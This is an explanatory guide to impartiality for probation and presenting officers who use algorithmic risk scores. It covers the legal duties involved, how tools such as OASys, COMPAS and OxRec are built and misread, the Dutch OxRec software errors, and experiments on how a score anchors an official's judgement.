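# How probation and presenting officers can stay impartial when using algorithmic risk scores

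## Which justice officials use risk scores, and what impartiality asks of them

In criminal justice, a risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to do a specific thing, such as commit another offence, miss a court date or break the conditions of release. A formula calculates it from facts such as age and criminal record. Risk assessment in the United States goes back to at least the 1930s, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer written just after Congress passed the First Step Act of 2018. For decades, before officials had formulas, it relied on the judgement of a psychologist, social worker or probation officer. By the time of the explainer, nearly every state and the federal system had some form of risk assessment.

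In England and Wales, HM Prison and Probation Service's *Probation court services policy framework* (2026) requires probation staff who write reports for sentencing courts to calculate a Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor and an All Reoffending Predictor. They must calculate a further predictor if the person being sentenced has ever committed a sexual offence. All of these are statistical tools, not language models.

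A risk score usually reaches a judge, parole board or tribunal through an official. Some of these officials make decisions themselves, some advise, and some argue for one side, so what counts as impartial conduct depends on their role.

### Who decides, who advises and who argues

The probation officer who writes a pre-sentence report advises the judge or magistrates, who decide the sentence. A court in England and Wales must obtain a report before it imposes a community order or a prison sentence, unless it considers one unnecessary. The officer interviews the defendant, calculates the risk scores, checks with police and children's services where the case calls for it, and proposes a sentence. The Sentencing Academy's *Pre-Sentence Reports* ranks the report as the sentencer's most important source of information about the offender.

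For certain violent, sexual and terrorism offences, the court must consider whether the offender is "dangerous", a legal finding that can lead to a life or extended sentence. Officers may give the court any information relevant to the risk of serious harm, but HM Prison and Probation Service forbids them to say whether they think the case meets the statutory threshold. An officer who presents a high score as a finding of dangerousness is therefore taking on a decision that belongs to the judge.

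After sentencing, by contrast, the supervising officer decides some things, such as how often someone must report. No judge reviews each of these decisions as the officer makes it, so a score can affect the person quite directly. The main international standard here is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2010)1* (2010), known as the Probation Rules. The rules are not binding, but member governments adopted them as a guide to law and practice. Under rule 5, supervision may not burden a person more than the court's decision provides, or more than the seriousness of the offence or the "properly assessed risks of reoffending" require.

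In the United States, a pretrial services officer often puts a questionnaire to the defendant, and a tool turns the answers into a score, sometimes with a recommendation to release or detain. Some tools use only court records. Bail information officers in England have a much narrower role. They supply facts, such as whether an address is available and whether a support service will take the person, and HM Prison and Probation Service tells them not to assess risk or recommend for or against bail. Even on bail conditions, they may report only what is suitable and available. However, if the defendant is already on probation, the report must also include the supervising practitioner's view of the defendant's suitability for bail.

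Before a prisoner's release, parole officers advise on whether release is feasible, any special conditions and any preparation the prisoner needs, as listed in rule 45 of the Probation Rules. After release, they supervise the person, who may be sent back to prison if an officer reports a breach. A parole board may also read a risk score in a pre-sentence report written years earlier, when the person's circumstances, and possibly the risk, were different.

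Presenting officers are advocates. The best-documented are Home Office presenting officers, who defend the department's decisions in immigration appeals. John Campbell, an anthropologist at SOAS in London who observed and interviewed these officers, writes in *The world of Home Office Presenting Officers* that people see them only when they enter a hearing room to defend a refusal of asylum or bail, or a criminal deportation. The First-tier Tribunal (2016), the lower of the two tribunals that hear these appeals, received 91,127 of them in the year to September 2015, and a presenting officer represented the Home Secretary at almost all the hearings.

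### What impartiality means for an adviser

The Council of Europe's *Commentary to Recommendation CM/Rec (2010) 1* (2010), which accompanies the Probation Rules, gives the most useful definition of impartiality for probation work. An officer who writes for the court pleads for neither the defence nor the prosecution, and supplies independent facts and opinion. The report is impartial if it includes everything relevant, whether or not that helps the offender. By this standard, a report is not impartial if the officer leaves out a low score because the offence was disturbing, or includes a high score but omits a year of sobriety that the formula didn't take into account.

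The Council of Europe asks report writers to let the court tell plain information apart from professional opinion. A percentage risk score makes this harder because it is an estimate based on other people but looks like a fact about the defendant. The defendant must also have a chance to comment on the report and challenge it, which is hard to do with a score given without explanation.

Rule 4 adds a ban on discrimination and a duty to take full account of individual circumstances. In its commentary, the Council of Europe warns that treating people as members of a group "can often lead to unfair discrimination". The Council evidently did not mean to rule out actuarial tools, even though they all work by placing a person in a group, because it also accepts them on condition that staff understand their limits and use them with professional judgement. The two passages are consistent if group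 statistics may inform the assessment of an individual but not replace it.

Civil servants have a separate duty to act with objectivity and impartiality, which section 7 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires the Civil Service Code to include. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, distinguishes general impartiality, which means treating all parties fairly and deciding on the merits of the case, from political impartiality, which means being able to serve a future government as well as the present one. Presenting officers are civil servants, and probation staff in England and Wales have been civil servants since the probation service was unified in June 2021. The position paper *Probation Court Work* (2021) expressed some unease that this change might put barriers between officers and the judges they advise.

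Officials' duty to carry out ministers' policy can conflict with their duty to assess each prisoner impartially. A minister may lawfully change policy, for example on who qualifies for early release, and an official who applies the new policy is still impartial. But an official who overstates a prisoner's risk because the minister wants fewer releases is no longer impartial.

### Impartiality for someone who represents a side

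The Home Office's *Code of conduct for presenting staff* (2023) requires officers to act with "objectivity and impartiality", and also to represent the decision-maker, cross-examine thoroughly and present a persuasive argument. These two demands mostly apply at different times, so they conflict less than they first appear to.

Before the hearing, the officer reviews the refusal and any new evidence and considers whether the department can still defend the decision, which is close to an impartial judgement on the merits. If the decision clearly cannot stand and the officer genuinely believes that the person may qualify for leave to remain, the Home Office's *Withdrawing decisions* (2020) forbids the officer to pursue the appeal. At the hearing, officers may argue the department's side, but they have a duty of candour. They must disclose relevant material whether or not it helps their case,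 tell the tribunal about case law that favours the appellant, and never knowingly let the judge be misled. An officer who relies on a high reoffending score in a deportation appeal would therefore also have to disclose a later, lower one.

Presenting officers sometimes act against their own side's interest. Richmond Chambers, an immigration law firm, describes an appeal by an Albanian family who had lost at the First-tier Tribunal. At the next level up, the presenting officer pointed the judges to Home Office guidance that helped the family. But immigration practitioners, though they act for the other side, describe a worse situation in general. In *Narrowing the issues and seeking disclosure*, the Electronic Immigration Network complains of "endemic, indeed systemic obstacles" in getting the Home Office to disclose its case clearly and in good time.

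### The rules against bias and against fettering discretion

Two older doctrines of English public law underlie these codes. The rule against bias disqualifies a decision-maker who has a stake in the outcome or has prejudged it. It also covers the appearance of bias. Since the House of Lords decided *Porter v Magill* in 2001, the courts have asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. A presenting officer could never pass that test, but does not have to, because someone else decides the appeal.

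The rule against fettering discretion deals with a different fault, which occurs when a public body adopts a policy on how to use a discretionary power and then refuses to consider whether a particular case might be an exception. In the leading case, the Board of Trade could make investment grants but had a policy of refusing them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions on gas cylinders at about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords let the refusal stand because a public body may follow a policy, or even a fixed rule of thumb, so long as it will listen to someone with something new to say.

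The reasoning about the £25 limit applies fairly directly to risk scores. If the law leaves reporting frequency to the supervising officer, putting everyone above a certain score on weekly reporting may be a sensible starting policy. It becomes unlawful when the officer refuses to hear why one of them is different. Tribunals have taken a similar attitude to guidelines for their own judges. In a 2004 asylum ruling reproduced by the Electronic Immigration Network, the tribunal wrote that its guidelines on hearings without a presenting officer "are not a strait-jacket".

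Strictly speaking, an adviser has no decision to fetter, but probation policy applies much the same idea. HM Prison and Probation Service sets out four steps for judging the risk of serious harm. The officer starts from the scores, weighs factors that raise or lower the risk, considers how imminent any harm might be, and only then assigns a level from low to very high. The service's Effective Proposal Framework, a digital tool, lists every sentence requirement for which the person is eligible. Officers must run it in nearly all cases, but here too they remain free to choose among the results.

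The policy lets officers depart from guidance, but they should document clear reasons when they do, since someone could challenge the departure. They need no comparable note when they follow it. It is reasonable to ask for reasons, but asking for them only when officers depart from the guidance makes following it less work for a busy officer.

### Four sources of inappropriate influence

An influence is inappropriate if it affects a decision without being a proper reason for it. Four kinds matter most in this work, and they often act together.

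The newest threat to impartiality is deference to the score, where an officer treats the score as final and stops examining the case. The Council of Europe warned in 2010 that statistical methods "can be seriously misleading if used uncritically".

Prejudice among officials long predates risk scores, and a score does not remove it, because the officer still chooses which facts to stress and when to depart from the result. HM Prison and Probation Service gives the example of a report that links a defendant to gangs because of their racial background. It also tells report writers to watch for unconscious bias, especially "when delivering at pace", and requires managers to guard against it, for instance by auditing reports.

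Employers can put pressure on officers' impartiality through political instructions, but more often they do so through caseloads that leave little time for each report. For *The quality of pre sentence information and advice provided to courts* (2024), HM Inspectorate of Probation examined 490 reports from 2022 and 2023, of which 347 were in the short format, 127 were oral and only 16 were full standard reports. The inspectors argue that enough writing time can reduce error and bias. This is a plausible inference more than a measured effect, since an officer with only an hour to write is likely to rely on what is already on the screen, such as a risk score.

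Loyalty to a side can also undermine impartiality. A presenting officer's job requires some loyalty, but it can spread into the parts of the job that require candour. Probation officers represent neither side, but they can come to favour one. Some side with the person they supervise, because good supervision depends on a close working relationship, yet they may later have to tell a court that the person is failing. Others drift towards the prosecution, whose papers are often the first thing they read.

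### How much weight a score deserves

None of this justifies ignoring scores. If 30 in every 100 past offenders with a given score went on to reoffend, an officer who knows nothing else about the person has no better estimate than 30%. The officer should then adjust that estimate using what they learn in the interview. Both the score and an officer's hunch generalise from a group of past cases, but the hunch relies on a smaller and less reliable sample, the cases the officer remembers. The Council of Europe holds that anyone who restricts a person's rights to protect the public should use the best available methods of assessment, and an officer who ignores a valid score fails to meet that standard as much as one who follows it blindly.

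Critics who think officials follow risk scores too closely point to how easily people misread them. The federal pretrial tool in the United States sorts defendants into five levels. Fewer than 20% of people in the top level break their release conditions by picking up a new charge, according to research by Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues reported in The Appeal, but a judge might take level five to mean an 80 to 100% chance of trouble. Officials also use tools for purposes they weren't designed for, such as reading a score for missing court as a score for reoffending.

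The opposite complaint is that officials disregard scores that favour the defendant. Human Rights Watch, in figures that The Appeal cites, found that judges in Santa Cruz County, California, agreed with 84% of recommendations to detain but only 47% of recommendations to release. In Alameda County, judges set bail for three-quarters of the defendants the tool had labelled low-risk. These figures cover judges, not probation staff, and the judges may have had information about the defendants that the tool lacked, so the gap does not by itself prove prejudice. It does show that both complaints can be true of the same court, which may defer to a tool's recommendations to detain and overrule its recommendations to release.

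## How a risk score is produced, and how errors in it go unnoticed

To build a risk score, developers take the records of people who went through the courts or prisons some years ago, check which of them later did what the score is meant to predict, and look for facts that distinguish them from the rest. An officer then enters the same kinds of facts about a new person, and a formula turns them into a probability. The officer sees the result but rarely the choices behind it, so a mistake can stay in the formula for a long time. A serious mistake in the Dutch probation service's main tool lasted from 2018 to 2025.

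### From past cases to a percentage

Developers first have to choose which event the score will predict. They usually want to predict offending, but no database records every offence, so they settle for rearrest or reconviction within a fixed period, often two years. Both depend partly on what the police and courts do. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, its residents run a higher risk of arrest than people who commit the same offences elsewhere, and a formula that predicts rearrest accurately will give them higher scores. Reconviction is better evidence that the person committed an offence, but it misses more offences. An officer who reads a 45% chance of rearrest and writes "45% likely to reoffend" has misstated what the tool estimates.

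The developers then choose the items that go into the formula. Some come straight from records, such as age or the number of previous convictions, and two officers with the same file should enter the same answers. Others are ratings that the officer makes after an interview. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch justice inspectorate's February 2026 report on probation algorithms, describes one tool of each kind, both for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. STATIC-99R gives points for ten mostly fixed facts, such as age, earlier convictions and whether any victim was a stranger. For STABLE-2007, the officer gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of thirteen items, including hostility, impulsive behaviour and cooperation with probation officers. An officer who finds a man difficult can sincerely rate him worse on cooperation, which raises his score without an override.

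Rated items have an advantage, though, because they can change. A score based only on age and criminal record stays the same when somebody stops drinking or finds work.

Developers usually set the weights using regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit the outcomes of past cases. The weights depend on one another. If drug misuse and unemployment often occur together, removing one from the formula changes the best-fitting weight for the other.

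An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose p is the probability of reconviction within two years, x is the sum of a person's weights, e is about 2.718, and p = 1/(1 + e^−x). Everyone starts at −2.0, which on its own gives about 12%. One man gets 0.9 for previous convictions, 0.6 for his age and 0.4 because the officer judges that he has no stable work:

x = −2.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.1, so p = 1/(1 + e^0.1) = 47.5%

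If the officer decides that his irregular warehouse shifts count as stable work, the 0.4 is not added, so x falls to −0.5 and p to 37.8%. With a threshold of 45% for "high risk", that one rating moves him out of the high band, although his circumstances are the same. For someone with no other risk factors, adding 0.4 would raise the probability by less, from 11.9% to 16.8%. Ratings have the most effect on people in the middle of the scale, where the boundaries between bands often lie.

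A band replaces the percentage with a word whose meaning varies between tools. On STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending. On OxRec, the general tool that Dutch officers used alongside it, "high" starts at 50% for any reoffending and 30% for violent reoffending. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid saw a risk of misreading because officers who use the sexual-offence tools get the band without a percentage.

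The next step is to recommend an action for the band. Whether a 45% risk justifies weekly reporting depends on how officials weigh the harm of a new offence against the burden on someone who wouldn't have reoffended anyway. Past cases can't settle that, so every recommendation includes a policy decision.

### Tools in England and Wales and the United States

Probation and prison staff in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which dates from the early 2000s. It is a long, structured assessment of matters such as housing, work, relationships, drug use and attitudes, many of which the officer rates. Separate formulas, called predictors, calculate the risk scores. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale uses only age, sex and criminal history, while the OASys General reoffending Predictor also uses the officer's ratings. The All Reoffending Predictor and the Combined Serious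 Reoffending Predictor, which officers must now calculate for court reports, are newer formulas of the same general type.

Ministry of Justice researchers tested the older predictors in a compendium of OASys research covering 2009 to 2013. They found that the predictors were worse at distinguishing future reoffenders from other people among men than among women, among younger people than among older people, and among Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity people than among white people. An officer should therefore rely on the scores somewhat less for these groups, although the scores were not necessarily too high. Such tests go out of date as policing and reconviction rates change, and good results for an old formula do not show that its successor works well.

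The ministry is developing a replacement for OASys called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch reported that a pilot had been running since December 2024 and that the ministry planned a national rollout in 2026. The Dutch errors arose during similar work, when formulas were moved into new software.

In the United States, the Public Safety Assessment estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. It uses nine facts about age, the current charge, and criminal and court history, and needs no interview. Its developers published the points for each fact, and each local court system decides which release conditions go with which scores. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), uses a 137-item questionnaire as well as records. Its scores, from 1 to 10, rank the person against a comparison group,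 so a 7 does not mean a 70% probability. The company keeps the weights secret.

Whether these tools use machine learning depends on the definition, though none of them is a language model. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid applies the term to the regression behind OxRec, and by that standard most modern risk scores qualify. Many people reserve it for methods such as random forests, which combine the results of hundreds of decision trees and have no simple list of weights. The OASys predictors, the Public Safety Assessment and, going by their maker's description, the COMPAS reoffending scales are not machine learning in that narrower sense. Philadelphia's probation department, however, worked with the criminologist Richard Berk to introduce a random forest in 2009 that sorts people into supervision levels.

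### What a percentage says about one person

The 47.5% in the invented example is the reconviction rate among past offenders with the same answers as this man. The formula contains no further information about whether he will be reconvicted.

Researchers check whether the percentages are calibrated, meaning that they match actual reoffending rates. If a tool gives 100 people a 20% chance of reoffending and only 10 do, it overestimates the risk for that group. Calibration alone is not enough, because if 30% of all offenders reoffend, a tool that gives everyone 30% is perfectly calibrated but does not help an officer tell who needs supervision. Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

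Two well-calibrated tools can give the same man different figures because each compares him with a different group. One might compare him with men of his age and record, and the other only with those who are also unemployed. The figure based on more relevant facts is usually more useful, though neither is his "true" risk.

When officers adjust a score based on what they learn in an interview, they should look for facts that the formula leaves out. If the formula already gives weight to a man's long record, an officer who raises his score because of that record counts it twice.

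Some psychologists argue that group figures are close to useless for individuals. In *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (2007), Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke calculated margins of error for individuals that covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. The statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid replied in 2015 that this calculation makes no sense, because a margin of error describes how well researchers know a frequency, and one person does not have a frequency. Imrey and Dawid have the stronger statistical argument. But a percentage from a small or old sample may be well off even for the group, and reporting it to the nearest whole number hides this.

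### How an equally reliable score can produce unequal errors

Suppose a tool sorts people from two groups, A and B, into high and low risk. In both groups, 60% of those it classes as high risk go on to have the predicted event, and it misses 40% of all the people who have the event. By these two measures it is equally reliable for both groups, but the event is more common in group A, where 50% of people have it, than in group B, where 30% do.

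| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the event | 500 | 300 |
| Have the event and a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
| Have a high-risk label but not the event | 200 | 120 |
| Do not have the event | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is therefore more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in group B. The general formula is

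FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false positive rate, b is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high-risk labels that prove right, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of events that the tool misses. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups and the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ as well. Better programming can't remove the gap, short of a tool that never gives a wrong high-risk label.

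This arithmetic underlies the best-known dispute about risk scores. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, compared COMPAS scores with later criminal records for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It counted medium and high scores as higher risk. Among defendants with no new offence on record within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants had been labelled higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. The opposite error, a low score for someone who did reoffend, affected 47.7% of white reoffenders and 28.0% of Black reoffenders.

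Northpointe's researchers replied the same year that a higher-risk label meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who had one went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, gives a formula for the false positive rate that depends partly on the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these, the formula gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica reported.

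The remaining disagreement is about which kind of equality matters. ProPublica's supporters are concerned with people who would not have reoffended but may lose their liberty because they were labelled high risk. They add that the base rates come from arrest data, which partly reflect where police look for crime, so a score that predicts recorded offences equally well for each race may not predict actual offences equally well. Northpointe's defenders focus on the official, who has to act on the label without knowing who will reoffend. To equalise the false positive rates, an agency would need a different threshold for each race, and some people with the same estimated risk would then get different labels.

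Northpointe's point is more relevant to an officer with a single case, because an officer who privately lowers every Black defendant's score makes the scores less accurate and treats people differently by race. ProPublica's point matters more to whoever decides what happens to people with a given label. If a high-risk label leads to an offer of drug treatment, a false positive does the person fairly little harm, but if it leads to months in jail, the unequal false positive rates are a serious injustice. Either way, about four in ten of the people with a higher-risk label in Broward County did not go on to reoffend.

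### OxRec and the Swedish prisoners

Unlike COMPAS, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) did not work as its makers intended when it was used in the Netherlands. All three Dutch probation organisations used it when they advised prosecutors and courts. It had been in use since April 2018, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid counted more than 43,500 uses a year in 2023 and 2024.

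Researchers at the University of Oxford derived the formula in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch organisations adopted it, they asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The formula heavily overestimated how many of them would reoffend. The developers then lowered everyone's result by the same factor, which corrected the average but left the Swedish weights unchanged. OxRec was also worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from those who did not in the Netherlands. Its AUC there was 0.68, which the inspectors class as "limited", compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

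The two countries also defined eleven of the thirteen items differently. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. And the Dutch organisations applied a formula built from data on prisoners to people serving sentences in the community and to suspects who had not yet been convicted.

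### The errors in the software

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid then compared the organisations' program code with the published formula and found three faults, all present since 2018. The most serious was that the software swapped the formula's two versions, using the one for prisoners on everyone else and the other on prisoners. Nearly half of Dutch ex-prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people who did community service or were under probation supervision, according to the Dutch news report *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (EenVandaag, 2026). The swap therefore made prisoners' risk scores too low and everyone else's too high.

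The software also wrongly treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, these people still got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. The two faults cancelled out for this group, so fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

The last fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the estimate of general reoffending, 0.512 instead of the published formula's 0.571. The error was fairly small. For example, it would have lowered a drug user's estimate from the correct 36% to about 34%.

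Two further problems came from leaving items out. The probation organisations dropped migration background from the original formula because it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. The developers then gave every person 30.75% of the weight for migration background, the share of Swedish prisoners who had one, instead of re-estimating the other weights. The original formula also included severe mental illness such as psychosis, but the Dutch test data had no information on it. The software scored everyone as if they had no such illness, and officers could not enter it, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low.

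### How many people got the wrong band

To measure the combined effect, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in total. For each one, it compared the result the developers had intended with the result the Dutch software produced. The software's percentage was at least slightly wrong in every combination. For general reoffending, it was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points.

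Many of these errors did not change the person's band. For general reoffending, 14.4% of the combinations came out in too low a band and 6.7% in too high a band, a little over 21% in total. For violent reoffending, about 6% came out in the wrong band, because the swapped formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less.

Newspapers presented the 21% as an error rate for real cases. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reported that the risk had been wrong in about a quarter of the probation service's advice. But the simulation counted each combination of answers once, however rare it is among real offenders. Presumably half of the combinations include psychosis, which is not true of any real caseload. The comparison also appears to treat the original formula, which includes migration background, as correct, so some of the "errors" come from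 removing an item that the organisations had good reason to remove. The true share of people who got the wrong band could be higher or lower than 21%.

### Neighbourhood and income

OxRec no longer included migration background, but it still included income and a "neighbourhood score". In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background make up a large share of some districts' residents. A member of parliament raised the issue in written questions, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020). The minister replied that the item selected people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity, and the probation organisations said that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity. Neither reply addresses the objection that the neighbourhood score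 might stand in for ethnicity without anyone asking about it.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both items as likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts such items only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that nobody had compared OxRec's accuracy with and without the two items. The organisations had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it shifted the result by only 0 to 2% on average. An item with so little effect is hard to justify as a substantial improvement, but two points are still enough to move someone with a 49% score into the high band.

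One argument for keeping the items is that neighbourhood and income correlate with reoffending, and ignoring such factors can make estimates less realistic. State Secretary Van Bruggen agreed with this in answers to a sceptical member of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). The government will have the items removed only if the review now under way finds the difference in treatment unjustified.

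### What officers heard about their own judgement

Official training material told Dutch officers that OxRec should supplement their judgement and that they could depart from it if they gave reasons. But a training podcast urged them not to disregard OxRec and told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also said that an officer who thought the risk was medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the score was only one or two points below the medium band, and adjust their professional judgement accordingly.

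The comparison with a coin can't have helped officers notice a faulty score. The swapped formulas would often produce scores that were too low for how dangerous a prisoner seemed, and the training encouraged officers to doubt themselves when that happened. Even before the software errors, the tool they were supposed to trust had an AUC of only 0.68 in the Dutch test.

The software's layout also made the score more prominent. Officers completed OxRec just before entering their final judgement, and the program automatically copied its percentage and band into the report. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid interviewed five officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could decide a doubtful case, while others stressed that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the score. Across the service, officers' final judgements matched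 OxRec in 78% of cases. The inspectors saw a risk of automation bias, but the figure does not prove that such bias occurred, since an officer's judgement and a formula's result will often agree anyway when both are based on the same criminal record.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

No person or committee was responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, staff advised on maintaining them as needed, and nobody had arranged to test the predictions again after 2018. The organisations also lacked software tests that could have caught the swap.

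Officers were poorly placed to catch the errors. They often never learn whether the people they assessed went on to reoffend, so they would not notice a run of bad predictions. They also could not see OxRec's weights, so they could not tell which answers had produced a high score. STATIC-99R's software, by contrast, shows the points for each item. The errors also tended to produce believable numbers. An officer who sees 34% has no reason to suspect that the correct figure is 39%.

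The error went unnoticed even though the developers had published the whole formula in a scientific journal. Anyone who had worked through a single prisoner's case by hand would have got a different answer from the software. Every advisory report stated the percentage and went to the defendant, prosecutor and judge. But publishing a formula helps only if someone checks the software against it, and each reader probably assumed that someone else had.

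### The pause and the repairs

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid told the boards of the three organisations of its first findings in July 2025. The boards repaired the swapped formulas that autumn, and the final report followed in December. The organisations stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, about seven months after the warning. When a member of parliament asked why they had not stopped sooner, Van Bruggen answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that the change affected many officers' daily work and that new working arrangements took time to prepare. The inspectors had called for quick repairs or a temporary stop, while noting the organisations' view that a stop would badly disrupt their work. Jessica Westerik, a director of Reclassering Nederland, spoke for all three organisations when she called the findings "both confronting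 and valuable", as quoted in Welingelichte Kringen's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*.

During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending with the same structured questionnaire, but with a second officer or a colleague's review in place of OxRec, according to the government's formal reply to the report, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The government wants OxRec back once the improvements are complete, because it thinks the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent. The organisations must first check the entire software against the formula. They have also commissioned the privacy assessment that data protection law required from the start, and are examining whether the EU's AI Act applies to OxRec.

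In its reply, the ministry mentions repairing the swap and making "some adjustments", but does not say whether these included the rule about prison stays of under six months. Correct software would not solve the problem of the Swedish weights either, for which the inspectors recommend periodic retraining. The tools for sexual offences remain in use. The inspectors found no faults in how the software calculates each tool's score, but it does not calculate the combined score that the tools' manuals require, and STABLE-2007 has no Dutch validation on record. Van Bruggen promised Parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

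### What the errors did to people's cases

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid did not examine whether the wrong scores changed officers' advice, or how prosecutors and judges used that advice. It found references to OxRec in 97 published court rulings, which shows that the scores reached judges but not that they changed any sentence. In Welingelichte Kringen's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, the Council for the Judiciary, which represents the Dutch courts, pointed out that probation advice is only one of the things judges consider. In the same report, the victims' organisation Slachtofferhulp Nederland warned that underestimating risk could have led to earlier leave, lighter conditions or less supervision than was appropriate.

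The government says nobody can now establish whether an algorithm led to anyone being punished more heavily than they should have been. It argues that officers always based their advice on a human judgement, and that no one can reconstruct what that judgement would have been with a different score. Asked whether anyone had demonstrably received such a punishment, Van Bruggen said no and referred to the reply from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid. But the ministry said only that the effect is impossible to establish, so Van Bruggen's answer offers little reassurance.

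The government is probably right that it can't recover each officer's reasoning, but it could still find out more than it has. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the organisations could have retrained OxRec on data they had collected since 2018. If those records still hold the answers that officers entered, the organisations could run those answers through a corrected formula and count how many real people got the wrong band. They could then review the files where the officer had agreed with a wrong band first.

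## How seeing a score changes an official's judgement

Dutch probation officers often agree with OxRec, but this doesn't show how often the score changed an officer's mind. To find out, researchers have to compare judgements of the same case with and without a score, usually in experiments with written cases. Most participants have been members of the public, although a few researchers have recruited judges or civil servants.

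### Anchoring on the number

People anchor when they start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little from it. Suppose an officer sees a reconviction score of 60% before she interviews a defendant. He tells her that he has started treatment for his drinking and no longer sees the friends he used to offend with, and the formula includes neither fact. In her pre-sentence report, she puts the risk slightly below the score. If she had interviewed him first, she might have called the risk medium. The report looks careful because she adjusted for the new facts, and a judge can't tell that she adjusted too little.

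Professional judges are prone to anchoring in experiments, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judicial decisions. It is less certain how strongly risk scores anchor people.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how a risk score affected the judgement of 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each was to miss court or be arrested if released before trial. One group saw only the profiles, while the other also saw the prediction of a machine-learning tool that the researchers had built to be about as accurate as those in American courts. Every defendant had been released, so the researchers could check the estimates against what happened, and they paid participants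 more for accuracy.

They calculated the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant as

I = (t − c)/(r − c)

where r is the score, c is the average estimate of people who did not see it, and t is the average estimate of people who did. If people put a defendant at 30% without the score, the score is 50%, and people who see it say 42%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 would mean that they ignored the score and 1 that they copied it. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

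It was sensible for participants to let the score influence them, because the tool was better at the task than they were. Their false positive rate fell from 17.7% to 14.8% when they saw the score, but it would have fallen to 10.1% if they had copied the tool. Of the 156 people who described their method, 79 started from the score and 58 formed their own view first. The two groups were about equally accurate, so this experiment shows that scores influence people, but not that starting from a score does harm.

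The influence was much weaker in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*. They asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, about 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica had studied COMPAS. Participants first predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Then they saw a statistical tool's prediction and could change their own. They changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, and 340 of those changes were towards the tool's prediction. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, while the tool's was 68%.

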